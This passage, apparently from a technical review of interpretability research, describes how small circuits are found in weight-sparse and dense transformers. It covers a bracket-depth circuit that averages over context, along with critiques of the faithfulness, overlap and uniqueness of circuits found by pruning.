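The circuits are sufficient by construction, because the search stops only when the remaining nodes do the task well enough. Testing whether they are necessary is more informative. When the team ablated only the circuit's nodes, performance on the task fell severely, so backup components evidently didn't compensate for much of the loss.

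Making a model of fixed size sparser gave smaller circuits but worse predictions of code. Using a wider model with the same number of nonzero weights gave smaller circuits and better predictions.

Counting edges gives sparse models an advantage. Five nodes feeding five others have 25 edges in a dense layer but perhaps only six in a sparse one, although a reader must understand ten nodes in either case. Some of the 16-fold difference could therefore come from counting edges rather than nodes. Sheng and Fu (2026) show in *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared* that comparing which components two circuits share raises further difficulties.

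### Closing a string

The team studied three circuits by hand, spending about a day on each. They chose circuits that looked simple, so these are not typical of the 20 tasks.

The circuit for closing a string has 12 nodes and 9 edges. Two neurons in an early feed-forward layer process the opening quotation mark. One is positive for both single and double marks, so it indicates only that a quotation mark is present. The other is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one.

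A later attention head uses the first signal as its key and the second as its value. Its query at the end of the prompt is always positive, so the head attends to the opening mark and copies its type. A positive value raises the score of `")`, and a negative value raises the score of `')`. The circuit doesn't use the words inside the string, so it works for strings the model has never seen. As described, though, it cannot favour the later of two opening marks, so code that contains an earlier string in the other kind of quotation marks would be a useful test.

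Gao and colleagues checked whether the query is constant. Zeroing it raised the loss on general code by 0.000147 per token, while fixing it at a constant value raised the loss by 0.000026. A constant therefore preserves about 82% of the query's benefit on general code, and the rest must depend on the text. The circuit uses 9 of the 41 edges of the two neurons and the head's key and value entries. The others presumably serve other purposes.

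### Measuring bracket depth by averaging

To choose between `]` and `]]`, the model needs to know whether it is inside a nested list. Gao and colleagues' simplified diagram of this circuit has seven nodes and four edges. It works in three steps:

- The token `[` produces a positive signal, the "open bracket detector".
- An attention head in the second layer gives every token almost the same weight, so its output is the average of this signal over the whole context.
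- A head in the fourth layer uses the average as its query. A fixed score absorbs this head's attention unless the average is high enough, in which case the head raises the score of `]]`.

The circuit thus treats a high density of opening brackets as a sign of nesting. This is a shortcut, because density also depends on how much other text there is. If the context has n tokens, b of them opening brackets, and each bracket contributes a signal of 1, then

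average = b/n

Suppose that the model answers `]]` when the average exceeds 0.07. The numbers here are invented, but the arithmetic is the circuit's:

| Context | Opening brackets | Tokens | Average | Model's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat list | 1 | 20 | 0.050 | `]`, correct |
| Nested list | 2 | 20 | 0.100 | `]]`, correct |
| Longer nested list | 2 | 40 | 0.050 | `]`, wrong |
| Flat list after a comment with a stray `[` | 2 | 24 | 0.083 | `]]`, wrong |

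The longer nested list has the same average as the flat list, so no fixed threshold could separate them. With a threshold of 0.07, the model fails on any list with two opening brackets once the context reaches 29 tokens.

Gao and colleagues found both kinds of error. An unmatched bracket in a code comment made the model close a flat list with `]]`. Long nested lists made it answer `]`, even when the team ran the whole unpruned network. These failures closely followed the fall in the averaged signal. This is strong evidence for the circuit, because the team predicted errors on inputs that the pruning search had not used.

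Long lists also caused errors in dense models of similar ability. Those models may average brackets in the same way, but any method that is less reliable in long contexts would produce the same errors. Gatmiry and colleagues' sorters also illustrate that failures on long inputs can have several causes.

### Tracking a variable's type

The third circuit predicts whether `.add` or `+=` follows a variable called `current`. When the code assigns `set()` or an empty string to the variable, one head copies the variable's name to the position of the assigned value. Later, when the name appears again, a second head uses it to find that position and copies the value's type from there. The two steps resemble those of an induction head.

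Gao and colleagues are less certain of this circuit, which they inferred mainly by inspecting the connections. The variable has the same name in every prompt, so the task doesn't show whether the method works for other names. The 20 tasks include a version with varying names, but Gao and colleagues didn't describe a circuit for it in the same detail.

### Nodes removed by hand

The diagram of the bracket circuit is simpler than the circuit found by the automatic search. Gao and colleagues removed some nodes that seemed redundant and rescaled two others to compensate. For example, the third layer repeats and amplifies the second layer's average, so they ablated the third layer's contribution and increased the second's.

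The team tested how redundant the third layer's contribution was on general code. Ablating it raised the loss by 0.004 per token. Replacing it with a scaled copy of the second layer's signal raised the loss by 0.0007, about 83% less, so the contribution is mostly but not entirely redundant. The team warns that rescaling can hide cases where one node serves several functions.

The parts in the simplified account have 283 edges to the rest of the network. The account also leaves out 11 attention channels and 48 feed-forward neurons, which have another 1,217 edges. Gao and colleagues doubt that anyone could have traced this circuit without knowing the task in advance.

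### Small circuits that misdescribe the model

In *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful*, Drori (2026) tested whether such a search can find circuits that the intact model doesn't use. The models had two layers and were trained on simple stories. One task was to continue a phrase such as "when leo ran to the beach" with the right pronoun. In a nonsense version, the correct next word was "is" after a male name and "when" after a female one.

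Pruning found a circuit of about 30 nodes that did the nonsense task with more than 95% accuracy, although there was no reason for the model to have learned that task. The real task needed about 10 nodes. Finding a small circuit that can do a task is therefore weak evidence that the circuit existed before pruning.

Another of Drori's experiments used prompts such as "when leo went to the shop, mia urged", where the answer is "him". A model can get this right by following either of two rules, which are to match the first name's gender or to choose the opposite of the second name's gender. The search used only prompts in which the two names had different genders, so it couldn't distinguish the rules. When both names had the same gender, the intact model was right 81% of the time, so it mostly followed the first rule. Drori ran the search 100 times and kept the 77 circuits that reached the target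 loss. Many of them gave the right pronoun a probability close to zero on same-gender prompts, so they must have followed the second rule.

One cause may be normalisation, a step in which the network divides its running vector by the vector's size. Removing nodes makes the vector smaller, so normalisation amplifies the few that remain. When Drori fixed the divisor at its value in the intact model, the circuits became much larger. They generalised better in one model but worse in a smaller one.

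Drori mostly replaced ablated nodes with zero instead of their average because this gave smaller circuits, and acknowledges that averages might have given more faithful ones. The experiments therefore don't refute Gao and colleagues' particular circuits, but they do make evidence from intact models more important. The bracket circuit has the best evidence of that kind. Gao and colleagues accept that mean-ablation is an imperfect test. In early trials, they found it much harder to pass a stricter test that replaces each supposedly irrelevant node with its value from some other text.

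Drori blames the pruning algorithm, not sparse training. In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) provide evidence about sparse training without searching for circuits. They ablated single feed-forward weights and recorded where in a large text the predictions changed. A language model then wrote a short program to describe those places, such as positions after verbs of speech like "shouted".

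To pass, a description had to cover at most half of the text. Restoring the weight only in the places described had to undo at least 75% of the damage, and restoring it everywhere else could undo at most 25%. Even in the best case, one of Gao and colleagues' models, only 15% of the nonzero weights had a short description that passed reliably on new text. The share was 9.6% in a sparse model of Drori's, 1.5% in a dense model with the same design, and 0.4% in a small Pythia model. Part of the gap between sparse and dense models may arise because single weights in dense models usually have effects too small to measure reliably.

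### Cost, scale and bridges to dense models

Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of similar ability, both to train and to run. Graphics processors are efficient at multiplying large solid blocks of numbers, but not numbers scattered among zeros. Gao and colleagues expect that these sparse models will never be as efficient as dense ones. They also couldn't keep the circuits simple beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, which Barez and colleagues still describe as a challenge in their November 2026 review.

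The team therefore tried to use a sparse model to explain an existing dense one. They trained the sparse model together with "bridges", which translate between the two models' internal values before each attention and feed-forward layer. Training rewards good predictions when a computation starts in one model and finishes in the other.

Gao and colleagues changed the entry that represents the type of quotation mark in a four-layer sparse model from double to single, and used a bridge to make the corresponding change in the dense model. The dense model's probability of answering with a single mark rose steeply. A similar change to an entry that distinguishes `while True`, which needs a colon, from `return True`, which needs a new line, had a weaker effect. Both results show that the bridge finds directions that influence the dense model's answer, but not that the dense model computes those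 directions with the same circuit as the sparse model.

Small circuits may not always require sparse training. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) report that about 100 feed-forward neurons are enough to control whether an ordinary model makes a verb agree with its subject. But each of those neurons is still densely connected, so this result is hard to compare with a count of edges.

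### Sparse Weight Decomposition

Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction*, look for sparse connections in a model that someone has already trained. They approximate each weight matrix as a product of two matrices that consist mostly of zeros:

W ≈ AB

Between the matrices A and B is a set of intermediate units. A connects each unit to a few inputs and B connects it to a few outputs, so an experimenter can ablate it like a neuron. The method chooses A and B to keep the layer's output on a sample of text as close as possible to the original, with a fixed limit on the number of nonzero entries.

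Yan and colleagues score a circuit by Q, the average difference between the logits of the right and wrong answers:

sufficiency = Q(circuit alone) / Q(whole model)

necessity drop = Q(whole model) − Q(model without the circuit)

For example, if Q is 4 for the whole model, 3 for the circuit alone and 1 without the circuit, sufficiency is 75% and the necessity drop is 3. If Q rises to 4.2 without the circuit, the drop is −0.2, so the circuit can hardly be necessary.

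They replaced all 48 attention and feed-forward matrices in GPT-2 Small, then fine-tuned the nonzero entries. For comparison, they trained a sparse model of their own with the same number of nonzero weights, 26.8 million. The two predicted text about equally well, with losses of 3.44 and 3.45. The decomposition needed 21 million tokens, while the sparse model needed 2.9 billion.

On two tasks, choosing a later year and choosing a pronoun, the methods gave broadly similar circuits. On the other two, completing a Python function's documentation and working out who receives something, ablating the sparse-trained model's circuits barely reduced performance or slightly improved it. The decomposed model's circuits were necessary on all four tasks.

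This is a warning that sparse training doesn't guarantee that the circuits found are necessary, but it is weak evidence against Gao and colleagues' results. The comparison model was only about 68% sparse, compared with 99.9% for the sparsest OpenAI models, and had no limit on its activations. Yan and colleagues also ranked nodes by a gradient-based estimate of their importance instead of learning a mask. Gao and colleagues had found that such rankings give much larger circuits than learned masks. Backup components could also hide the effect of an ablation, and if the model was already poor at a task, an ablation could lower its performance only slightly.

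The decomposition also scales better in one respect, since it has been applied to a model far larger than any sparse-trained one. Yan and colleagues used it to replace a single matrix in Qwen3.5-27B and again obtained circuits with fewer edges than the rival methods did, though the rest of the model remained as dense as before.

### Pruning a vision model after training

*Sparse but Not Simpler* (Zhang, 2026) tested whether setting weights to zero is enough to make circuits simpler. If it were, ordinary pruning could produce simpler circuits with much less compute. Zhang used the pruning method Wanda to remove 70% or 90% of the weights in DeiT-III, a transformer that classifies photographs, and retrained the model to recover accuracy. For each of 100 classes, such as "American alligator", Zhang then used a learned mask like Gao and colleagues' to find a small set of nodes that reproduced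 the model's decisions about that class.

Zhang guarded against the problems Drori had found. Zhang required each circuit to match the model's own decisions instead of the correct labels, and limited normalisation so that it could not amplify the remaining nodes. Zhang also compared circuits only after trimming them to reproduce their models equally well.

| Weights removed | Circuit's share of all nodes | Weights in the circuit, compared with the dense model |
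|---|---|---|
| None | 15.0% | – |
| 70% | 15.6–15.8% | about 3 times fewer |
| 90% | 15.8–15.9% | about 9 times fewer |

Pruning greatly reduced the number of weights in the circuits, but by no more than in the rest of the network. Removing 70% of a model's weights leaves 3.3 times fewer overall, and removing 90% leaves ten times fewer. The number of nodes in the circuits rose slightly.

The circuits did contain the weights that the classes depended on. In a model pruned to 70% without retraining, restoring the weights in each class's original circuit undid 93% of the damage to that class. Restoring the same number of weights from other classes' circuits or from random nodes undid at most 42%.

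Because of Zhang's result, it matters whether sparse training reduces nodes as well as edges. Drori's replication counted nodes. On two of three tasks, all three sparse models had smaller circuits than the dense model. On the third, only two of them did, and the difference was smaller. Sparse training therefore seems to do more than delete edges, although Drori's main comparison didn't correct for normalisation. Zhang suggests that a network trained with few weights can organise its computation around them, while pruning removes weights from a computation that is already organised. Training DeiT-III from scratch with sparse weights would test this explanation directly.

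## Boolean expressions in Code Llama, and whether such circuits hold up

About a year before Gao and colleagues published their weight-sparse models, Bhaskar, Wettig and colleagues (2024), in *Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning*, looked for small circuits in Code Llama-13B, an ordinary pretrained and instruction-tuned model with 13 billion weights. The task appeared only in the prompts, which asked the model to decide whether expressions such as "(True or False) and (not True)" are true. In 2026, several studies tested how much a circuit found in this way reveals about a model.

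### Removing connections instead of components

Each attention head or feed-forward part takes as input the sum of what earlier components have added to the running vector. Edge Pruning treats each term of that sum as a separate edge, so it can cut the edge between two heads and leave their other connections intact. Code Llama-13B has 3,872,820 edges, partly because each head has separate inputs for its queries, keys and values.

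The search uses pairs of prompts that differ in a detail that changes the answer, such as "True and False" and "True or False". If yⱼ is component j's output on the original prompt and ỹⱼ is its output on the altered one, component i receives

Σ [zⱼᵢ · yⱼ + (1 − zⱼᵢ) · ỹⱼ]

where the sum runs over all earlier components. An edge with z = 1 carries its normal value, and an edge with z = 0 carries the value from the altered prompt. As in Gao and colleagues' search for nodes, the program adjusts these switches by gradient descent, with a penalty for keeping more of them. Here the aim is to match the full model's predictions, and z can lie anywhere between 0 and 1 until the program rounds it at the end.

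As with other patching between paired prompts, a removed edge still carries whatever the two prompts have in common, so a tiny circuit doesn't mean the model could evaluate expressions without the rest of the network.

### Two compiled models with known circuits

Nobody knows the true circuit of an ordinary trained model, so Bhaskar and colleagues also tried their method on two models made with Tracr. Tracr is a compiler that turns a program into the weights of a small transformer without any training. It assigns each step of the program to particular components, so researchers know which edges the computation uses.

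One program gives the fraction of tokens so far that are the letter x, and its circuit has a single attention head and a single feed-forward part. The other reverses a list. Edge Pruning recovered both circuits exactly, so the search can find the right answer in very simple networks. For the list-reversing model, it was easy to make the penalty too weak or too strong, but running the search for many more steps solved this. An ordinary model has no known circuit to check the settings against.

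### Instructions and demonstrations

The original set of Boolean expressions, from BIG-Bench Hard, has only 250 examples, so Bhaskar and colleagues wrote a program to generate thousands more. Each expression had three to six truth values and up to three levels of nesting. The team searched for one circuit using prompts with an instruction to evaluate the expression, and another using prompts with three demonstrations instead. The table gives accuracy, with the share of answers that match the full model's in brackets.

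| | Edges | With the instruction | With demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | 3,872,820 | 82.0% | 89.3% |
| Instruction circuit | 1,041 | 79.3% (90.0%) | 74.5% (79.0%) |
| Demonstration circuit | 1,464 | 75.8% (84.5%) | 87.3% (91.3%) |
| Edges in both circuits | 653 | 72.5% (79.8%) | 68.3% (72.5%) |

With more than 99.96% of the edges removed, each circuit came within three points of the full model's accuracy on its own kind of prompt. Its individual answers matched the model's less closely. If every answer was "True" or "False", we can infer from the figures that the instruction circuit answered correctly on about 20% of the prompts the model got wrong, and the demonstration circuit on about 31%. A circuit that contained the model's whole procedure would make the same errors as the model.

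Each circuit also worked fairly well on the other kind of prompt, but the instruction circuit scored almost 15 points below the full model on prompts with demonstrations. The two circuits share 653 edges, which make up 63% of the instruction circuit and 45% of the demonstration circuit. Bhaskar and colleagues conclude that the model relies on shared mechanisms for the two kinds of prompt, noting that random circuits of these sizes would share only 0.4 edges on average. A circuit for an unrelated task would be a stricter comparison, since many tasks may need some of the same edges.

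The differences between the Code Llama circuits are also hard to interpret, because some of them may come from the search and not from the prompts. Overlap, usually measured as the number of shared edges divided by the number that appear in at least one circuit, is 35% here. Each search took about 35 hours on 32 graphics processors, so the team ran only one per prompt. In GPT-2, they ran twelve searches on the same task, changing only the random starting values, and most pairs of circuits overlapped by 40% to 70%.

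Bhaskar and colleagues traced only a small part of the demonstration circuit by hand. In an expression such as "a and b", one head attends from "and" to "a". A later head attends from "b" to "and" and reads the first head's output. Together the two heads could compute the expression's value, but the team did not test this.

### Consistent parts and specific parts

Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, propose two further requirements for a circuit. It should be consistent, meaning the model uses mostly the same parts for different examples of the task. It should also be specific, meaning it matters more to its own task than other tasks' circuits do. Li and Subramani tested five pretrained models with 2.6 to 4 billion weights on two-digit addition, Boolean logic, working out who receives something, finding an object's colour in a passage, and two sets of science questions.

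For each of 1,000 examples per task, they estimated how much each part of the model affected the answer and kept the top 10%. A task's circuit consisted of the parts that they had kept for at least half of its examples. Reuse is the average share of an example's parts that belong to the task's circuit. For specificity, they ablated whole circuits and measured the loss of accuracy:

specificity gap = loss from ablating the task's own circuit − average loss from ablating the other five circuits

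They did this for whole components (attention heads and feed-forward parts) and for single neurons, and estimated the effects with two methods, EAP-IG and RelP.

| | Whole components | Single neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Median reuse, EAP-IG | 88.6% | 3.9% |
| Median reuse, RelP | 78.4% | 4.5% |
| Specificity gap, EAP-IG | 0.7 points | 29.4 points |
| Specificity gap, RelP | 5.4 points | 26.8 points |

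Circuits made of whole components were consistent across examples of a task but hardly specific to it, while circuits made of neurons were specific but had few neurons in common across examples. The size of the units partly explains this difference. A feed-forward part contains thousands of neurons, so removing a whole one is likely to damage performance on any task. The EAP-IG circuits in the two Gemma models consisted almost entirely of feed-forward parts, and the circuits for Boolean logic and for working out who receives something could be identical.

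Addition was an exception. When Li and Subramani ablated only the components in addition's circuit that were not also in another task's, accuracy fell by 95% on addition and by 25% on the other tasks.

Their results on Boolean logic are less informative. Four of the models scored between 57% and 72%, where guessing would score about 50%, so ablation had little above-chance accuracy to remove. Only Qwen3-4B, at 88%, did about as well as Code Llama.

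The circuits found also depended heavily on the method used. EAP-IG and RelP circuits for the same task overlapped by only 23% at the level of whole components, while EAP-IG circuits for two different tasks overlapped by 56%.

Edge circuits like Code Llama's could be more task-specific than circuits of whole components, because two tasks may use the same feed-forward component through different edges. Ablating the Boolean circuits while the model does addition would test this.

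### Two mechanisms in one circuit

A circuit search usually combines evidence from a whole dataset. If a model solves some examples in one way and others in another, the search may merge the two mechanisms. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* tests this by mixing an addition task with one that requires retrieving the item the prompt has placed in a particular box. The paper's score for each circuit is like the sufficiency score for Sparse Weight Decomposition, except that it first subtracts the result of ablating every component, so the full model scores 1 and an empty circuit scores 0. The table shows circuits with 5% of the edges in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

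| Examples used in the search | Score on addition | Score on boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Addition only | 0.92 | −0.17 |
| Boxes only | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| Half of each | 0.92 | 0.70 |

Each single-task circuit failed on the other task, so the model does the two tasks differently. Yet one circuit found on a mixture of the tasks did at least as well as each single-task circuit, and 98% of its edges were in one or both of them. A high score therefore doesn't show that the model used the same mechanism for every example. Code Llama's circuits have less room for multiple mechanisms because they contain under 0.04% of the model's edges, compared with 5% for these circuits, but 1,464 edges could still hold more than one.

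A single task can also involve several mechanisms, like the two routes by which Llama-70B filters a list. The same paper compared 136 pairs of task variants in three models. Both circuits worked on the other variant in 43 pairs, only one did in 86, and neither did in 7. The one-way results are weak evidence of different mechanisms. In one pair, the circuit for adding three numbers also worked for two, but the circuit for two did not work for three, which would also happen if longer sums used the same mechanism with extra parts.

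Some Boolean expressions can be solved with an obvious shortcut. Any expression of the form "(…) or True" is true, and any of the form "(…) and False" is false, whatever the brackets contain. Bhaskar and colleagues' sample prompts include both forms. Code Llama could use the shortcut where it applies and a fuller procedure elsewhere, and a single circuit search could merge the two into one circuit. Scoring the circuit separately on expressions that the shortcut can and can't solve would help test this.

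Separating mechanisms automatically would be more general. The paper groups examples by which edges seem to matter for each one, then searches for a circuit in each group. On the seven pairs where neither circuit had worked on the other variant, the grouping mostly separated the two variants. The resulting circuits divided the examples clearly in four of the seven pairs, compared with two for random groups. In the other pairs, the method did not consistently do better than random grouping.

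### How ties can create overlap

Sheng and Fu examined how the method of comparing circuits affects the conclusion. They trained transformers with about 416 million weights from scratch to predict the next step of short proofs in Lean, a language for computer-checked mathematics. Some proofs need one rule, as in proving "p and q" from p and q. Others combine rules, as in proving "(p and q) or r" from the same facts. A program generates the problems with random names and an irrelevant premise, so the correct step is always known.

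Sheng and Fu compared a dense model with one in which 75% of the weights were zero. For each circuit, they listed the ten attention heads with the most connections. The lists overlapped by 0.67 on average, which is equivalent to sharing eight of the ten heads. But many heads were tied, and the program broke ties by head number, so it tended to choose the same heads in both models. When they recalculated the overlap for the same circuits but broke ties at random, it fell to 0.03, equivalent to sharing about half a head.

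They also compared groups of connections, which overlapped by 0.163, compared with 0.155 expected from random choices weighted by the same scores. The low overlap may reflect a real difference, because separately trained networks can learn different methods, as Gatmiry and colleagues' sorters did. A high overlap can be equally uninformative. The results of two searches on the same model overlapped by 0.78 to 0.80, but for the sparse model, random sets of the same size overlapped by 0.75 to 0.77.

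Other results were more stable. Sheng and Fu ranked models with different training histories by circuit size, and the ranking stayed the same when they repeated the searches and when they represented attention heads differently. They recommend that researchers report how they extracted and compared circuits, how they broke ties, and how much overlap to expect from random selection.

### Why the right answer doesn't fix the circuit

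Many procedures can correctly evaluate a Boolean expression, and a network can carry out any one of them with different sets of parts. Suppose ten edges each add 0.2 to the right answer's lead over the wrong one, and a circuit needs a lead of 1. Any five edges would be enough, so there are 252 equally small circuits, some pairs of which share no edges.

Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, proved a general version of this argument under certain assumptions and searched for such circuits in GPT-2. In their main task, the model is told that John gave something away and must identify Mary as the recipient. They found one circuit, then searched again with a penalty for reusing its edges. The two circuits had 1,158 and 1,289 edges and overlapped by only 4.1%. Both always chose the right name when the team set every other edge to zero, a stricter test than using replacement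 values as Bhaskar and colleagues did.

This doesn't show that the intact model runs two independent circuits. When Chen and colleagues removed either circuit from the full model, accuracy fell to about 46%, although more than 90% of the other circuit's edges remained. The second circuit must therefore depend on the 96 shared edges, or work properly only when the rest of the network is inactive, as some of Drori's circuits may have done.

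A small core of edges does seem to matter. By intersecting many circuits, Chen and colleagues found 11 edges that scored over 90% on their own, and three of these scored 86.7%. When they banned those three edges, they found no circuit that scored above 80% on the whole task, but they did find accurate circuits for each order of the two names separately. They take this as evidence that no edge is indispensable. The result also fits the finding that one task can contain several mechanisms.

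Edge Pruning's results also depended on its objective. When it used its usual objective, matching the full model's probabilities for every possible token, the lowest overlap between two circuits for the same GPT-2 task was 34%. When Chen and colleagues scored only the answer to the task, the lowest overlap was 6.4%. Fewer circuits could meet the usual objective because it required reproducing more of the model's behaviour.

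*Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) reports that several circuits could reproduce a network's behaviour, that one circuit could have several interpretations, and that several algorithms could match the same network's internal states.

A compiled model avoids much of this uncertainty because its program specifies the steps and its compiler determines where in the network they are carried out. Researchers can therefore check the circuit they recover as well as the model's answer. But networks compiled with Tracr have little of the redundancy that training produces, so exact recovery of a single circuit doesn't show which one a search would return if there were many.

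### The case for circuit analysis

Chen and colleagues don't think their results make circuits meaningless. Each circuit still contains parts that affect the answer, and they suggest treating it as one of several ways the model can do the task. This is weaker than claiming to have found the mechanism, but it still rules out explanations the parts can't support.

Li and Subramani defend circuits that many tasks share on the grounds that a model may develop general operations, such as retrieving an item from the prompt, and use them for many purposes. The shared parts would then be worth studying for themselves. This is plausible for the attention heads. In Llama-3.2-3B, two of the three heads that belonged to all six circuits attended to the relevant parts of the prompt, such as the digits in addition. The third attended mostly to the marker at the start of the text. Li and Subramani did not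 analyse the other 14 shared components, which were feed-forward parts.

A circuit's individual parts may also change while its algorithm stays the same. Sheng and Fu cite Tigges and colleagues, who found that algorithms and types of component can persist through training and across model sizes even when different attention heads implement them. Low overlap between two lists of heads would then be weak evidence of whether the models solve the task in the same way.

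The best reply to doubts about such circuits is an experiment on the intact model whose result could have counted against them. In a sparse model, Sheng and Fu ablated the parts of each combined-proof circuit that were absent from the corresponding single-rule circuits. Accuracy on combined proofs fell from at least 97.5% to between 29.5% and 94%, depending on the task, while accuracy on single-rule proofs stayed above 99%. The effect was therefore specific to combining rules, although it was small for some tasks and the test used only one training run.

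Gao and colleagues tested their bracket circuit in a different way, by using it to predict errors that the whole model then made. Bhaskar and colleagues likewise advise checking any finding from a circuit on the full model. When they removed single edges from GPT-2 and from its circuits, the edges that mattered most to the model also mattered to the circuits. They did not report this check for Code Llama.
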